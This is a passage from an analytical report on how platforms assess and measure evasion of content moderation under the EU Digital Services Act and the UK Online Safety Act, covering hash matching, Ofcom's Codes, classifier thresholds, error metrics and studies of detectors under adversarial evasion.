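- The test purchases showed what consumers were likely to receive, without showing why. Some unsafe toys may have got through because sellers disguised them and others because nobody checked. An assessment of evasion has to separate the two, because they need different remedies.

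### How platforms describe evasion

The best single document on what very large platforms write in their risk assessments in practice is the second yearly report of the European Board for Digital Services (2026), the body in which national DSA regulators work together. The report, dated 1 July 2026, surveys the published risk assessments of 23 very large platforms and two search engines, and also draws on audits and submissions from civil society groups.

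Evasion occurs with nearly every kind of illegal content. Marketplaces describe sellers who return under new identities or make superficial changes to a product's listing. Social networks report users who disguise the sale of restricted goods with slang and emojis, and people who post hate speech and change tactics as enforcement changes. Facebook's assessment is unusually direct in describing people who "persistently adapt to evade detection" and return through new accounts after a block. Some civil society groups add that automated systems are limited in their ability to detect coded speech and text inside images in certain languages, including minority languages.

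The European Board for Digital Services also describes groups that organise mass reports, or file abusive copyright and trademark notices, to get lawful posts or a competitor's products removed. An assessment that covers only evasion will miss this manipulation. The obvious remedy for missed content can also make it worse, whether that is a lower threshold for acting on content or a quicker response to reports.

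None of the passages on illegal content that the Board quotes from platforms' assessments gives a rate at which disguised material gets through. The Board chose these passages as illustrations, and the full assessments may include such figures, but the lack of measurement has drawn complaints before. Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration*, a review by two European civil society organisations of how platforms assess risks to elections and public debate, found no substantive progress between the first round and the second and asked for measurable indicators of whether mitigation works.

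The platforms report combining automated detection with human review to reduce evasion. Some retrain their classifiers on reviewers' decisions, and some test their models, share data with other platforms to find coordinated accounts, or stop repeat offenders from opening new shops. Civil society groups suggested testing moderation results against a reliable set of labelled examples. They also suggested judging scam accounts on their whole history, since removing one scam advertisement doesn't stop the network behind it.

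A platform can't assume that copying these practices makes it compliant. The Board says its report is not guidance on Articles 34 and 35, and the report does not identify any measure as good or best practice. In the UK, by contrast, a provider that follows Ofcom's Codes of Practice is treated as meeting the corresponding duties. That protection covers safety measures, but the provider must still do its own risk assessment.

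### What a sound entry on evasion contains

Neither law prescribes a form for recording evasion, but criticisms by Ofcom and the Commission suggest that a sound entry should describe the tactic precisely enough for a moderator to recognise it and give evidence that people are using it on the service. The entry should also estimate how much gets through, name the control that is supposed to stop it, and report a test of that control. Finally, it should name an owner with the authority to change the control.

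Below is a specimen for the social network, with invented figures. It concerns the fraud classifier and the vendor's letter.

| Part | Entry, 10 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Tactic | Fraudsters advertise fake investments in substitute wording that the classifier did not learn in training. A confidential annex lists the terms. |
| Evidence of use | The vendor's letter of 2 September; 212 user reports in August and September; two notices from a consumer group. Most examples are in Dutch and Polish. |
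| How much gets through | In September, reviewers read a random 40,000 of the 4 million EU posts about money. They found 120 fake offers. The classifier had caught 81 of the 90 in plain wording and 3 of the 30 in coded wording. Scaled up, it misses about 2,700 coded offers a month. The coded sample is small, so the true catch rate could be anywhere from 2% to 27%. |
| Control | Since 1 October, staff have reviewed investment posts from accounts less than 30 days old that ask readers to get in touch, before those posts can appear. The vendor expects to deliver a retrained classifier in January. |
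| Test of the control | A second random sample of 40,000 in October contained 25 coded offers. The control had stopped 19 (76%). The target was 80%. All six misses came from older accounts, so the team will extend the rule to accounts that have been idle for a year. Staff held about 6,000 posts in the month. About 4,100 were lawful, with a median delay of five hours. |
| Owner | The head of fraud operations, by name. She reviews the figures monthly and must reopen the entry if the catch rate falls below 60% or users report a new style of wording. |

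Overall, the classifier caught 84 of the 120 fake offers in September, or 70%. If a platform recorded only that figure, its records would show that the classifier was mediocre but would not identify any specific weakness.

The entry includes the October test because a documented control can still fail in practice. The test needed a fresh random sample because posts that users report are mainly offers that have already got through, so testing only on those would have made the control look far less effective than it was. The entry also includes the figure for delayed lawful posts because Article 35 requires platforms to consider how their measures affect fundamental rights, including freedom of expression. A rule that held 400,000 lawful posts to stop 1,900 scams would be hard to call proportionate.

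The entry shows that the company measured the problem and put a person in charge of it within about ten weeks. Company lawyers may dislike the entry because it also shows that the control missed its target and gives a regulator a date from which the company knew. But the vendor's letter and the 212 user reports would establish much the same date without it.

The motorcycle forum doesn't need random samples. In an entry of a few lines, it could record that the vendor has warned of coded investment offers and that a search of the past three months of posts on the classifieds board found two. It could then name the volunteer who now reads new classified adverts each evening, and note that the forum's owner will repeat the search in January and record the results.

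## Choosing detection tools and setting their thresholds

The social network in the specimen entry had to choose its own target, stopping 80% of coded offers, because neither the DSA nor the OSA sets a minimum catch rate or a maximum error rate for detection tools. In the UK, Ofcom's Codes of Practice recommend certain tools to certain services and describe how to configure them, and Ofcom can order an individual service to use an approved tool. EU law mostly leaves the choice to the platform and limits what an authority may demand.

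### Hash matching for intimate images

Ofcom's most detailed wording on how well a detection tool must work is in its measure against intimate images shared without consent. It announced the measure on 18 May 2026, ahead of most of the package it had proposed in June 2025. Ofcom's *Detecting intimate image abuse* (2026) explains that some services already use hash matching to detect these images, that the evidence suggests it works, and that generative AI is making the abuse more common.

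The text is in Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026). It covers images and videos that users post publicly. It applies to large services (those with over 7 million monthly UK users) at medium or high risk of this abuse. It also applies to other services at high risk if they are pornography sites or file-sharing services or have more than 700,000 monthly UK users. Providers rate their own risk, so one that underrates it also escapes the measure. The chat app with 4 million UK users would be covered if it were rated high risk, but its direct messages would not. Ofcom expected the measure to take effect in autumn 2026, and on 9 September Ofcom (2026) warned firms that they had only weeks left to prepare.

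The measure deals with evasion and altered copies through its choice of technology, though it mentions neither. Providers should use perceptual hash matching, which Ofcom's *Platforms should use detection technology to stop spread of illegal intimate images* (2026) describes as catching "the same or similar versions" of an image. The only exception is for video, where a provider may use cryptographic matching, which finds only exact copies, if its set of hashes does not support perceptual matching.

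A provider must also choose how similar two images have to be to count as a match. The measure asks for a setting that "strikes an appropriate balance between precision and recall", and the provider should take three matters into account:

- the risk of intimate image abuse on the service, including any reasonably available information about how common it is there
- the proportion of detected content that turns out to be a false positive
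- how well the provider's systems identify false positives

Two of the three factors concern wrongful matches, and none is the share of abusive images that the tool misses. Ofcom also classes the whole passage as a safeguard for users' freedom of expression and privacy. Evidence of evasion therefore has to be considered under the first factor, as information about how much abuse is on the service. That reading seems natural enough, because fifty altered copies that users have reported are information about prevalence. But a provider that never looks for altered copies will have little such information.

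The provider should review the tool's performance and the balance at least every six months. It should keep a written record of how it struck the balance, what information it considered and what it changed after each review. When a weakness is known, a regulator may find this record the most useful part of the measure.

Suppose the social network finds altered copies of listed images at distances of 33 to 38 bits from the originals, just outside its limit of 30, and raises the limit to 40. It will catch those copies but also some innocent look-alikes, so the measure requires it to consider the new proportion of false positives. It will also have more manual work because of a rule about unverified hashes.

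An unverified hash is one that nobody confirmed as coming from an abusive image when it went into the database. Such hashes are common in this field. StopNCII.org, the database that Ofcom uses as its benchmark, lets people create hashes of their own intimate images on their own devices, so that nobody else has to see the pictures. The first time an upload matches an unverified hash at a given configuration of the technology, the provider should treat the match only as a reason for suspicion and review the upload. If the provider raises the limit to 40, it should therefore review the first match to each unverified hash again.

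The provider should also take reasonable steps to add a hash of any abusive image it discovers that is missing from its databases, including an altered copy that got past the tool. The rule for removing hashes is stricter. If an innocent look-alike matches a listed hash, the provider should not remove the hash for that reason alone, unless it reasonably believes the two hashes are identical. Otherwise, the provider could delete the hash of a real abusive image because of a single false match.

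Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for search services* includes a parallel measure for search engines, with the same wording on precision and recall.

### The decisions of 16 November 2026

On 16 November 2026 Ofcom decided to recommend, for the first time, that certain providers use technology to detect child sexual abuse images that nobody has yet identified. Detecting these images generally requires a classifier, because hash matching cannot find them. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Updates to the Illegal Content and Protection of Children Codes of Practice* (2026) lists a new Code on proactive technologies for unknown content and amendments to four existing Codes.

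According to its *Online Safety* page (2025), Ofcom extended hash matching for known child abuse images to more services, including pornography services where users post content. It also recommended hash matching for terrorism content, which is harder because a propaganda image may be illegal in one post and lawful in a news report. One respondent to an earlier Ofcom consultation pointed out that terrorism also lacks standard definitions and hash databases.

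None of this is in force yet. Murray (2026), the minister, told Parliament in *Updates to Ofcom’s Online Safety Codes of Practice* that Ofcom may issue the new Codes if neither House objects within 40 days, and that they take effect 21 days after that. Martin (2026) reports a start date of February 2027 in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*. He adds that Ofcom will not apply the rules where they would "materially compromise the security" of a service, but that high cost or the need for a redesign will not be enough on its own to exempt a service.

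Ofcom left out the broadest part of the June 2025 package. In *Ofcom's proactive technology measures*, the lawyer Graham Smith (2025) writes that it would have required certain relatively large platforms to research whether suitable technology existed to detect fraud and some other illegal behaviour, assess it against Ofcom's criteria and, if appropriate, use it. They would also have had to bring their existing tools into line with the criteria where feasible. Ofcom called this "principles-based", but Smith questioned whether it was simply vague. He argued that a duty to detect and remove posts interferes with freedom of expression, so it must meet human rights law's standards of clarity and certainty, and that the proposal contained no concrete parameters.

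Ofcom will now consult in spring 2027 on technology for a wider range of harms. Martin reports that Ofcom had "a high degree of confidence" only in tools for child abuse images. This is the second time Ofcom has dropped automated fraud detection. Its first consultation suggested matching posts against fraud-related keywords, allowing for small variations, but the final Codes of December 2024 omitted the idea. Ofcom therefore recommends no tool for detecting the investment fraud in the running example, and the company uses the network's classifier by choice.

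### Following the Codes when a tool can be evaded

Section 49(1) of the OSA protects providers that follow the Codes. Following them is optional, and Ofcom explains that a provider may take "alternative measures" if it records what it did and how this meets its duties. The Act does not address a provider that follows a measure while knowing that users can get around it, so whether it is protected depends on the wording of the Codes.

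The exception for video is the easiest case. Ofcom knew when it wrote the exception that cryptographic matching misses altered copies, and providers that use it know this too. If a provider meets the exception's conditions, it is hard to see how this weakness alone could put it in breach of the safety duties in section 10.

A provider should use perceptual matching "effectively", which the measure defines as having a suitable hash function, an appropriate and regularly updated set of hashes, and an appropriate balance between precision and recall. This definition sets no minimum catch rate, so a provider can meet it even if some altered copies get through. However, a provider is probably no longer following the measure if it has evidence of altered copies just outside its matching threshold and leaves the threshold unchanged through two six-monthly reviews without recording why. It would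 then lose the protection of section 49(1) and have to defend its system directly under section 10. It is less clear whether a hash function remains "suitable" once offenders have learned to defeat it, because the measure does not define the word.

A provider could also lose the protection by not following the Codes' management measures, which relate to the same duties. According to Ofcom's *Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026), a draft consolidated version, every provider should name a person who has to explain its decisions about risk, including the risk that remains after it has taken the recommended measures. Large providers, and those at risk of several kinds of illegal content, should track evidence of new kinds of illegal content from complaints, moderation and law enforcement. Large services at risk of several kinds of illegal content should also have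 an internal team to check that their measures "are effective on an ongoing basis". The natural reading is that a provider must take all the measures recommended for a duty to count as complying with it. On that reading, perfect hash matching would not protect a large network that ignored many reports about altered copies.

A provider that follows every fraud measure in the Codes may count as complying with section 10 without running a fraud classifier, because no measure recommends one. If it does run one, it has less protection when the classifier removes lawful posts. A provider that takes measures containing the Codes' safeguards for speech and privacy also counts as complying with its section 22 duties to have particular regard to freedom of expression and privacy. This protection does not extend to a classifier the provider chooses itself.

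This result is defensible because providers need to know in advance what is enough, and Ofcom can amend the Codes when a tool stops working. But amendment is slow. Ofcom proposed the intimate image measure in June 2025 and expected it to take effect more than a year later, while a new coded phrase can spread in days.

### Technology Notices

For terrorism content and child sexual exploitation and abuse content, Ofcom can impose requirements as well as make recommendations. Under section 121 of the OSA, it may give an individual provider a Technology Notice if it considers this necessary and proportionate. According to Ofcom, a notice can require the provider to use accredited technology to find such content and swiftly take it down, or to prevent users from encountering it. For child abuse content only, a notice can instead require the provider to use its best endeavours to develop or find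 technology that meets the minimum standards of accuracy.

Ofcom may not recommend in a Code that providers use proactive technology to analyse private content, so an offender can avoid the recommended tools by moving to direct messages. A notice about child abuse content can cover both public and private communications, but one requiring accredited technology against terrorism content can cover only public ones. Martin reports that campaigners wanted Ofcom to have images scanned before encryption, but Ofcom says it has no power to regulate people's devices. For encrypted group chats, Ofcom's revised guidance lets a platform judge the whole group by its profile picture, its description or coded terms backed by a UK police report.

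Before Ofcom can order a provider to use accredited technology, Ofcom or someone it appoints must accredit the product against minimum standards of accuracy. The Secretary of State approves and publishes those standards on Ofcom's advice. Ofcom gave that advice on 8 May 2026, and the standards came into force in September. According to Martin, Ofcom had not announced any accredited products by mid-November.

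Ofcom's *Technology notices consultation*, from December 2024, proposed assessing products in two stages. Every product would go through an audit-based assessment, in which the developer submits evidence about how it built, tested and maintains the product. A product that passed might then face independent performance testing, in which Ofcom or a third party would run it on a test set. According to MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026), Ofcom kept the audit in its final advice but rejected mandatory independent testing for now, citing legal, technical and cost concerns.

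In its response to the consultation, the National Crime Agency (NCA), which leads the UK's work against serious and organised crime, thought that testing every product on the same real abuse images could build trust, but asked who would supply, check and store them legally. It also wanted the test sets to have an explicit ratio of harmless to illegal items. Ofcom did not accept a fixed ratio, but it agreed that the mix matters, because nearly everything these tools scan in real use is harmless. A test set that was half illegal images would make a tool look far more precise than it would be on a live service.

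Ofcom also objected that, if it prescribed named test sets within the audit, it would have no easy way to know whether developers had used extra processing to artificially improve their results. This is a good reason for independent testers, rather than developers, to run the official test. Under the audit, Ofcom still relies on results that developers produce on data they choose, although it will ask for evidence that the data are suitable.

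Several respondents raised the problem of offenders who adapt, and the NCA wanted accredited technology to cope with changes in their methods. Another respondent noted that machine learning models need regular retraining because the material they process keeps changing. X wanted continuous evaluation on its own platform rather than on hypothetical services. Ofcom replied that many of the points about robustness had merit and that its objectives already covered them or now did so more explicitly, but its examples concern different services, devices and levels of demand. The maintenance objectives are more relevant to offenders who adapt, since under them developers should show that a product performs consistently over time and have criteria for retraining it. Ofcom left testing on a particular platform until it considers issuing a notice.

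Ofcom accredits individual products rather than kinds of technology. In its consultation response, the company Cyacomb argued for accrediting kinds of technology and asked which changes would take a product outside its accreditation. When it sets up the scheme, Ofcom will decide how software updates affect re-accreditation. A developer that retrains its model every month to keep up with offenders produces a slightly different product each time. If each version needed new accreditation, providers under a notice could end up using an older version that offenders had already learned to evade.

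### The EU's ban on general monitoring

Article 8 of the DSA prohibits any general obligation on intermediaries to monitor content or "actively to seek facts or circumstances indicating illegal activity". Smith sees this as the main difference from UK law, because the OSA's duties to prevent users from encountering illegal content provide for the kind of monitoring that the DSA bars authorities from requiring.

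Platforms may still monitor voluntarily, and most large ones do. Under Article 7, a host does not lose the hosting exemption merely because it looks for illegal content in good faith and with diligence. Article 8 restricts what the Commission, national regulators and courts can order, but it does not prevent them from ordering a host to deal with specific content. How far such orders can reach depends on how broadly "specific" is interpreted.

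The Court of Justice of the European Union partly defined general monitoring in cases under an earlier directive with the same ban. In *SABAM v Netlog* (2012), a Belgian music rights society wanted a social network to filter everything all its users stored, indefinitely and at the network's expense. The Court held that this would be general monitoring. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook Ireland* (2019), an Austrian politician who had won an order against a defamatory post wanted Facebook to remove copies of it too. The Court held that national courts may order a host to remove identical posts. They may also order it to remove equivalent posts, whose message is essentially unchanged, if the host can rely on automated tools and does not have to assess the content independently.

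A court can order a host to remove reposts of a banned statement that swap two words, if the order specifies what counts as equivalent. Coded wording that only insiders understand is much harder to cover, because somebody has to interpret each post. These orders therefore help least against the users who disguise their content most thoroughly.

### Filters that cannot tell lawful from unlawful

In *Poland v Parliament and Council* (C-401/19, 2022), Poland challenged Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive. Article 17 makes large content-sharing platforms liable for infringing uploads unless, among other things, they make best efforts to keep out works that rightsholders have identified to them. Poland argued that this forces platforms to filter uploads automatically and so violates freedom of expression.

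The Court agreed that platforms with huge numbers of uploads have no practical alternative to automatic filtering and that this limits freedom of expression. It still upheld the provision because the directive contains safeguards: platforms' cooperation with rightsholders must not block lawful uploads, such as parodies and quotations, users can complain, and general monitoring is ruled out. The Court held that a filter that might not distinguish adequately between lawful and unlawful content, and so could block lawful communications, would be incompatible with the right to freedom of expression under Article 11 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. The law also cannot require platforms to block content if they would have to assess it independently to establish that it is illegal.

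The EU adopted the DSA later that year, so the judgment does not interpret it. But the judgment's reasoning rests on the Charter, which binds the Commission when it enforces the DSA. The Commission could presumably tell a platform that its fraud controls were inadequate, but it could not require a filter that removed many lawful posts in order to catch disguised ones. A platform that chooses to install such a filter is subject to Article 14(4) of the DSA, which requires it to enforce its terms with due regard to users' fundamental rights.

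The Court did not set an acceptable error rate. Advocate General Saugmandsgaard Øe, who advised it on the case, would have ruled out automatic filtering wherever current technology produces a significant rate of false positives, but he did not give a number for "significant" either. Matching against a verified list of child abuse images should pass his test easily, since such images are illegal in practically any context. A classifier that looks for coded investment offers is more likely to fail it, because ordinary people also write enthusiastic posts about their investments.

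### Lowering the threshold

The fraud classifier from the specimen entry shows how these rules conflict. Scaled up to the full month, the September sample gives an estimate of about 12,000 fake offers among 4 million posts about money, 3,000 of them in coded wording. The classifier removed posts that scored above 0.90. Staff now estimate what would have happened at two lower thresholds.

| Threshold | Fake offers removed | Coded offers among them | Lawful posts removed | Share of removed posts that were lawful |
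|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 8,400 | 300 | 1,200 | 13% |
| 0.70 | 9,750 | 1,200 | 15,000 | 61% |
| 0.50 | 10,900 | 2,100 | 120,000 | 92% |

Lowering the threshold to 0.70 catches four times as many coded offers and removes about ten lawful posts for each additional fake offer. Lowering it again to 0.50 catches another 900 coded offers, but removes about 91 lawful posts for each additional fake offer. Even at 0.50, the classifier removes only 3% of all lawful posts about money, but that is still many posts per fake offer because lawful posts outnumber fake offers by more than 300 to one.

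Keeping the threshold at 0.90 is hard to reconcile with the company's duties to protect users. The company knows that nine in ten coded offers get through, and Article 35 of the DSA requires it to mitigate that risk. If posts from UK users follow the same pattern, section 10 of the OSA also requires proportionate measures.

A threshold of 0.50 would be hard to reconcile with the network's duties to protect speech under Article 14(4) of the DSA and section 22 of the OSA. If *Poland* applies as its reasoning suggests, no EU authority could require that threshold. The network would also have to explain its decision to every user whose posts it removed. If one in twenty of the 120,000 lawful posts led to a complaint, qualified staff would have to supervise 6,000 extra complaints a month, which would take 1,000 hours at ten minutes each.

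At a threshold of 0.70, the network has some trouble meeting each set of duties, and neither law specifies how low the threshold should go. Having moderators review posts that score between 0.70 and 0.90 would help. They would have about 15,000 more posts to read each month, which at a minute each is roughly 250 hours, or less than two full-time jobs. If they judge the posts correctly, the network catches all the extra fake offers flagged at 0.70 without removing the extra lawful posts. A company with £10 billion in revenue would struggle to argue that two moderators are a disproportionate burden. Reviewing everything down to 0.50 would take about 11 more people and find another 1,150 fake offers, so whether that burden is disproportionate is a closer question.

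The control in the specimen entry does better than any of these thresholds. It held new accounts' investment posts for review if they asked readers to get in touch, and it delayed roughly two lawful posts for every coded offer it stopped. Coded posts get low scores because they are written to look ordinary, so a threshold low enough to catch them also catches many ordinary ones. A rule based on who is posting and what they want the reader to do relies on features that are harder to disguise.

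Fraudsters may also respond to a lower threshold by changing their wording again. The network would then keep removing 15,000 lawful posts a month while catching fewer and fewer coded offers. It should therefore check the effect of any new threshold within weeks, because Ofcom's six-month interval for hash matching would be too long for wording that changes this quickly.

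## Measuring errors when attackers adapt

The network has to count its mistakes to check whether a new threshold works, and the mistakes that evasion causes are the hardest to count. When moderation software removes a post, the outcome is a true positive (TP) if the post breaks the rules and a false positive (FP) if it doesn't. When the software leaves a post up, the outcome is a false negative (FN) if the post breaks the rules and a true negative (TN) if it doesn't.

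Successful evasion turns true positives into false negatives and leaves the numbers of false positives and true negatives unchanged. Nearly every post on a large service is a true negative, so a measure that includes true negatives may barely change as evasion spreads.

### A worked example

Suppose users post 10 million items in a month, and 10,000 of them break a rule. The system removes 9,000 items, 8,730 of them correctly. The next month is identical, except that 4,000 of the 10,000 rule-breaking items use a disguise that the system catches only 5% of the time. It catches 200 of those and, as before, 87.3% of the other 6,000 (5,238), for a total of 5,438 true positives.

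| Figure | Formula | Before evasion | After evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | TP | 8,730 | 5,438 |
| False positives | FP | 270 | 270 |
| False negatives | FN | 1,270 | 4,562 |
| True negatives | TN | 9,989,730 | 9,989,730 |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 97.0% | 95.3% |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 87.3% | 54.4% |
| Overall accuracy | (TP + TN) / all posts | 99.98% | 99.95% |
| Prevalence among all posts | (TP + FN) / all posts | 0.100% | 0.100% |
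| Prevalence among posts left up | FN / (FN + TN) | 0.013% | 0.046% |

Overall accuracy is useless here because it stays above 99.9% while the number of missed posts more than triples, and a system that never removed anything would score 99.90%. Precision is almost as uninformative. It falls by less than two points, and only because correct removals decrease while wrongful removals stay at 270. A manager might well attribute that fall to chance or conclude that the system has become too aggressive.

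Recall and the prevalence of violations among posts left up both reveal the problem. Removals also fall by 37%, from 9,000 to 5,708, which the platform can see without sampling. But removals would also fall if fewer people were breaking the rule, so the drop is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove evasion.

### Estimating what the system missed

A platform can easily estimate precision by having people check a sample of removed posts. Recall depends on the number of false negatives, which are scattered among nearly 10 million posts that nobody has flagged. The usual method is to have people label a random sample of the posts left up, then scale up the number of violations they find.

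After the evasion in the example, a random sample of 100,000 posts would contain about 46 missed violations, give or take 13. The count typically varies by about its square root, here 7, and 95% of samples fall within about twice that. Scaled up to all posts, the range is 3,300 to 5,900 missed violations, which puts recall between 48% and 62%. A sample of the same size a month earlier would have contained about 13, give or take 7, for a recall of 81% to 94%. The ranges don't overlap, so the platform would notice the change. At thirty seconds a post, however, each sample takes more than 800 hours to review. A sample of 10,000 would be more practical, but it would contain about one missed violation in the first month and four or five in the second, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

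In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) used both kinds of sample on Bluesky, a social network that publishes its moderation labels. They checked 1,000 posts that Bluesky had labelled as harmful and agreed with 83.7% of the labels. They also checked 1,000 posts drawn at random from the whole network and judged 27 harmful, of which Bluesky had labelled only six, a recall of 22%. With so few harmful posts in the sample, the true recall could be anywhere from about 10% to 40%, but it is clearly far below the 83.7% precision.

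That gap does not show evasion. When the researchers examined 36 harmful images that Bluesky's automated system had missed, 22 had scored fairly high but below the threshold, and 14 showed things that none of its rules covered. Both kinds of miss can happen without anyone disguising an image. To measure evasion, reviewers also have to record whether each missed post was disguised, as the network did in its example entry.

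Platforms can sample more efficiently by drawing more posts from where violations are likely. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Pinterest has run daily for over a year to measure the share of views, not posts, that go to rule-breaking content. A post is more likely to be sampled if it has more views or a higher risk score from Pinterest's own classifiers. The system then weights each sampled post to correct for its chance of selection, so the estimate remains right on average.

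Evasion makes this design less precise because a well-disguised post gets a low risk score. The sample will seldom include such a post, but will give it a very large weight when it does, so the estimate fluctuates from day to day. Dobi and colleagues note that drift in the scores can appear as wider margins of error. A margin that widens for no obvious reason may therefore be an early sign of evasion.

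### When the labels are wrong

All of these estimates use someone's labels as the correct answers. Two of the Bluesky researchers labelled the same 2,000 posts as safe or unsafe and agreed on 91%. Chance alone would have produced about 56% agreement. Cohen's kappa, the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that they achieved, was 0.80. The researchers agreed with Bluesky's own labels much less often on subtle categories. They endorsed only 51% of its "rude" labels, partly because they saw replies without the surrounding conversation.

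Small labelling errors matter enormously when violations are rare. Suppose reviewers wrongly mark one innocent post in 1,000 as a violation. In the sample of 100,000 they would report about 146 violations, 100 of them imaginary, and the platform would estimate its recall at 27% instead of 54%. Pinterest can correct for this with a formula:

true prevalence = (measured prevalence − f) / (r − f)

Here r is the share of real violations that the labeller recognises, and f is the share of innocent posts that it wrongly marks. The correction works only if the platform knows f very precisely. In the example, misjudging f by one in 2,000 would introduce an error as large as the prevalence. It is more practical to have a second person check every post marked as a violation, since there are only 146.

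Pinterest labels content with a large language model and reports that this cut costs more than tenfold compared with human review, at comparable quality. Results were less encouraging in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026), where a language model relabelled texts that people had already classified and matched their labels 86.4% of the time. Of the roughly 4,200 texts that people had judged not hateful, it marked 748 as hateful. Those texts were far closer to hate speech than ordinary posts are, so the model would make fewer such errors on a random sample. It would still need to make almost none, because few posts in such a sample are hateful.

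The opposite error is more dangerous when attackers evade the software. If reviewers don't recognise the new disguise, they will mark disguised posts as innocent, just as the software did. Of the 4,562 missed posts in the example, 762 are in plain form and 3,800 are disguised. If reviewers recognised half of the disguised posts, they would estimate recall at 67%. If they recognised none, they would estimate it at 88%, slightly higher than before the evasion began. A larger sample would not correct this error, and it would make the platform more confident in the wrong number.

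A random sample describes only the period it came from, so a platform has to keep drawing new ones. Reviewers' knowledge also goes out of date, so they need continued training in the disguises attackers currently use, ideally with help from people outside the company.

### Testing with disguised content

In adversarial testing, a platform runs disguised content through its system and counts how much the system catches, so it does not have to wait for rare violations to turn up in a sample. *Xuanwu* (2026) describes a model for moderating social platforms and tests it on 2,504 disguised images of eight kinds, separately from its ordinary moderation test of 5,881 items.

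An adversarial test measures recall on disguised content but cannot measure how many people use the disguise. A platform needs both to work out overall recall:

overall recall = (1 − s) × recall on plain posts + s × recall on disguised posts

Here s is the share of rule-breaking posts that are disguised. In the example, s is 40%, so overall recall is 0.6 × 87.3% + 0.4 × 5%, or 54.4%. If only 4% of rule-breaking posts were disguised, overall recall would be 84%, even though recall on disguised posts would still be 5%.

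These tests become outdated faster than random samples because attackers stop using some of the disguises in the test set. Engineers also tend to train the classifier on the examples it failed, so its score on the old test rises whether or not it has become better at recognising new disguises. The platform has to keep replacing the test material and should keep some of it away from the people who train the classifier.

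### Studies of systems under evasion

Many recent studies report an F1 score, which combines precision and recall in one number: 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). In the worked example, F1 falls from 0.92 to 0.69.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) report one of the steepest drops in classifier scores in *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity*. They took 2,294 pairs of Korean sentences, one toxic and one neutral, and produced disguised versions modelled on real posts. Of the three toxicity classifiers they tested, the best one trained on plain sentences scored 95.1 out of 100 on plain text and 53.7 on disguised text, close to what guessing would achieve. Training it on disguised sentences raised the disguised score to 89.6 without lowering its score on plain text. However, the training and test disguises came from the same set of rules, so this shows that a classifier can learn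 to handle kinds of disguise it has already seen, but is much weaker evidence that it can handle new ones.

*Double Down on Defense* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested eight perceptual hashes that use neural networks on three sets of images. Attackers with full knowledge of the system got an altered copy past it 98.6% of the time on average, compared with 20.6% for attackers without that knowledge. The gap suggests that keeping a platform's settings secret helps protect it against evasion, and that a leak would be serious.

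The researchers' defence cut these rates to 11.8% and 1.3%. It slightly alters the original image before publication, then compares several noisy versions of each pair of images. Photographers could use it to protect new work, but it is poorly suited to child abuse images because the originals are already in circulation and the platform holds only their hashes.

Commercial classifiers have similar trouble with coded language. For *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent five million queries to five widely used moderation services, including OpenAI's, Amazon's and Microsoft's. All five missed too much implicit hate speech, which expresses hostility in coded terms without slurs. They also flagged too much lawful speech, such as replies that challenge hate speech. A platform that buys such a service cannot fix both problems by moving the threshold for flagging posts.

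Updating detectors helps less than one might hope. *HateBench* (2025), a benchmark by Shen and colleagues, tested hate speech detectors on text written by language models, including simulated campaigns designed to evade detection. Becker and colleagues repeated the work the following year and confirmed its overall findings, though they found that it had slightly overstated the detectors' weaknesses. OpenAI's newer moderation model resisted the campaigns only slightly better than the older one.

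The F1 score falls when violations become rarer, even if the detector catches the same share of them, so some apparent losses in performance are partly an effect of the metric. *HateBench* reports that Perspective, Google's toxicity detector, had an F1 score of 0.878 on text from GPT-3.5 and 0.621 on text from the newer GPT-4. But about 72% of the GPT-3.5 texts were hateful, compared with 30% of the GPT-4 texts, which probably explains a good part of the drop.

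The same effect makes it harder to interpret the results of *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025), which tested 20 models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. Most models' scores on hateful posts fell, with GPT-4o's going from 0.76 to 0.60, and the researchers conclude that models struggle as language changes. However, one model apparently marked every post as harmless. If so, its scores imply that about half of the 2017 posts were hateful but only 29% of the 2022 posts. Given those shares, GPT-4o's scores imply that it caught about 81% of the hateful posts in both years.

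Classifier performance probably does decline over time. *HALTT* (2026), which builds a historical dictionary of hateful terms, cites earlier studies that consistently found sharp drops when classifiers were tested on text from a period far from their training data. *Hatevolution* found no sign that models ranking high on four standard fixed tests also ranked high on the dated posts. A platform choosing a classifier by its published benchmark score should therefore also test it on the platform's own recent posts.

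### What appeals can show

Platforms can also collect a record of their errors with almost no extra effort by tracking the appeals that users win. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) counts 165 million decisions that users appealed through platforms' internal systems. Platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million. The Commission describes these as decisions against users' own content or accounts, so they are evidence of false positives, not of evasion.

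The 30% covers only removals that users chose to appeal, so it does not mean that nearly a third of all removals were wrong. In the worked example, suppose that 40% of the 270 people who wrongly lost a post appeal, and 3% of the 8,730 who rightly lost one. The platform receives 370 appeals and, if it judges them all correctly, reverses 108, or 29%, even though its precision is 97%. If users appeal at the same rates after the evasion, the platform receives 271 appeals and again reverses 108, or 40%. The reversal rate has risen although the system has made no more wrongful removals. A manager who saw only that rate might raise the threshold and let even more prohibited posts through.

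Davy reports in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* that Meta's actions against adult nudity roughly doubled in late 2024, to 66.6 million in a quarter. The number of appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled. This suggests Meta was wrongly removing more posts, but we can't tell from appeals how many more, because some groups of users appeal much more readily than others.

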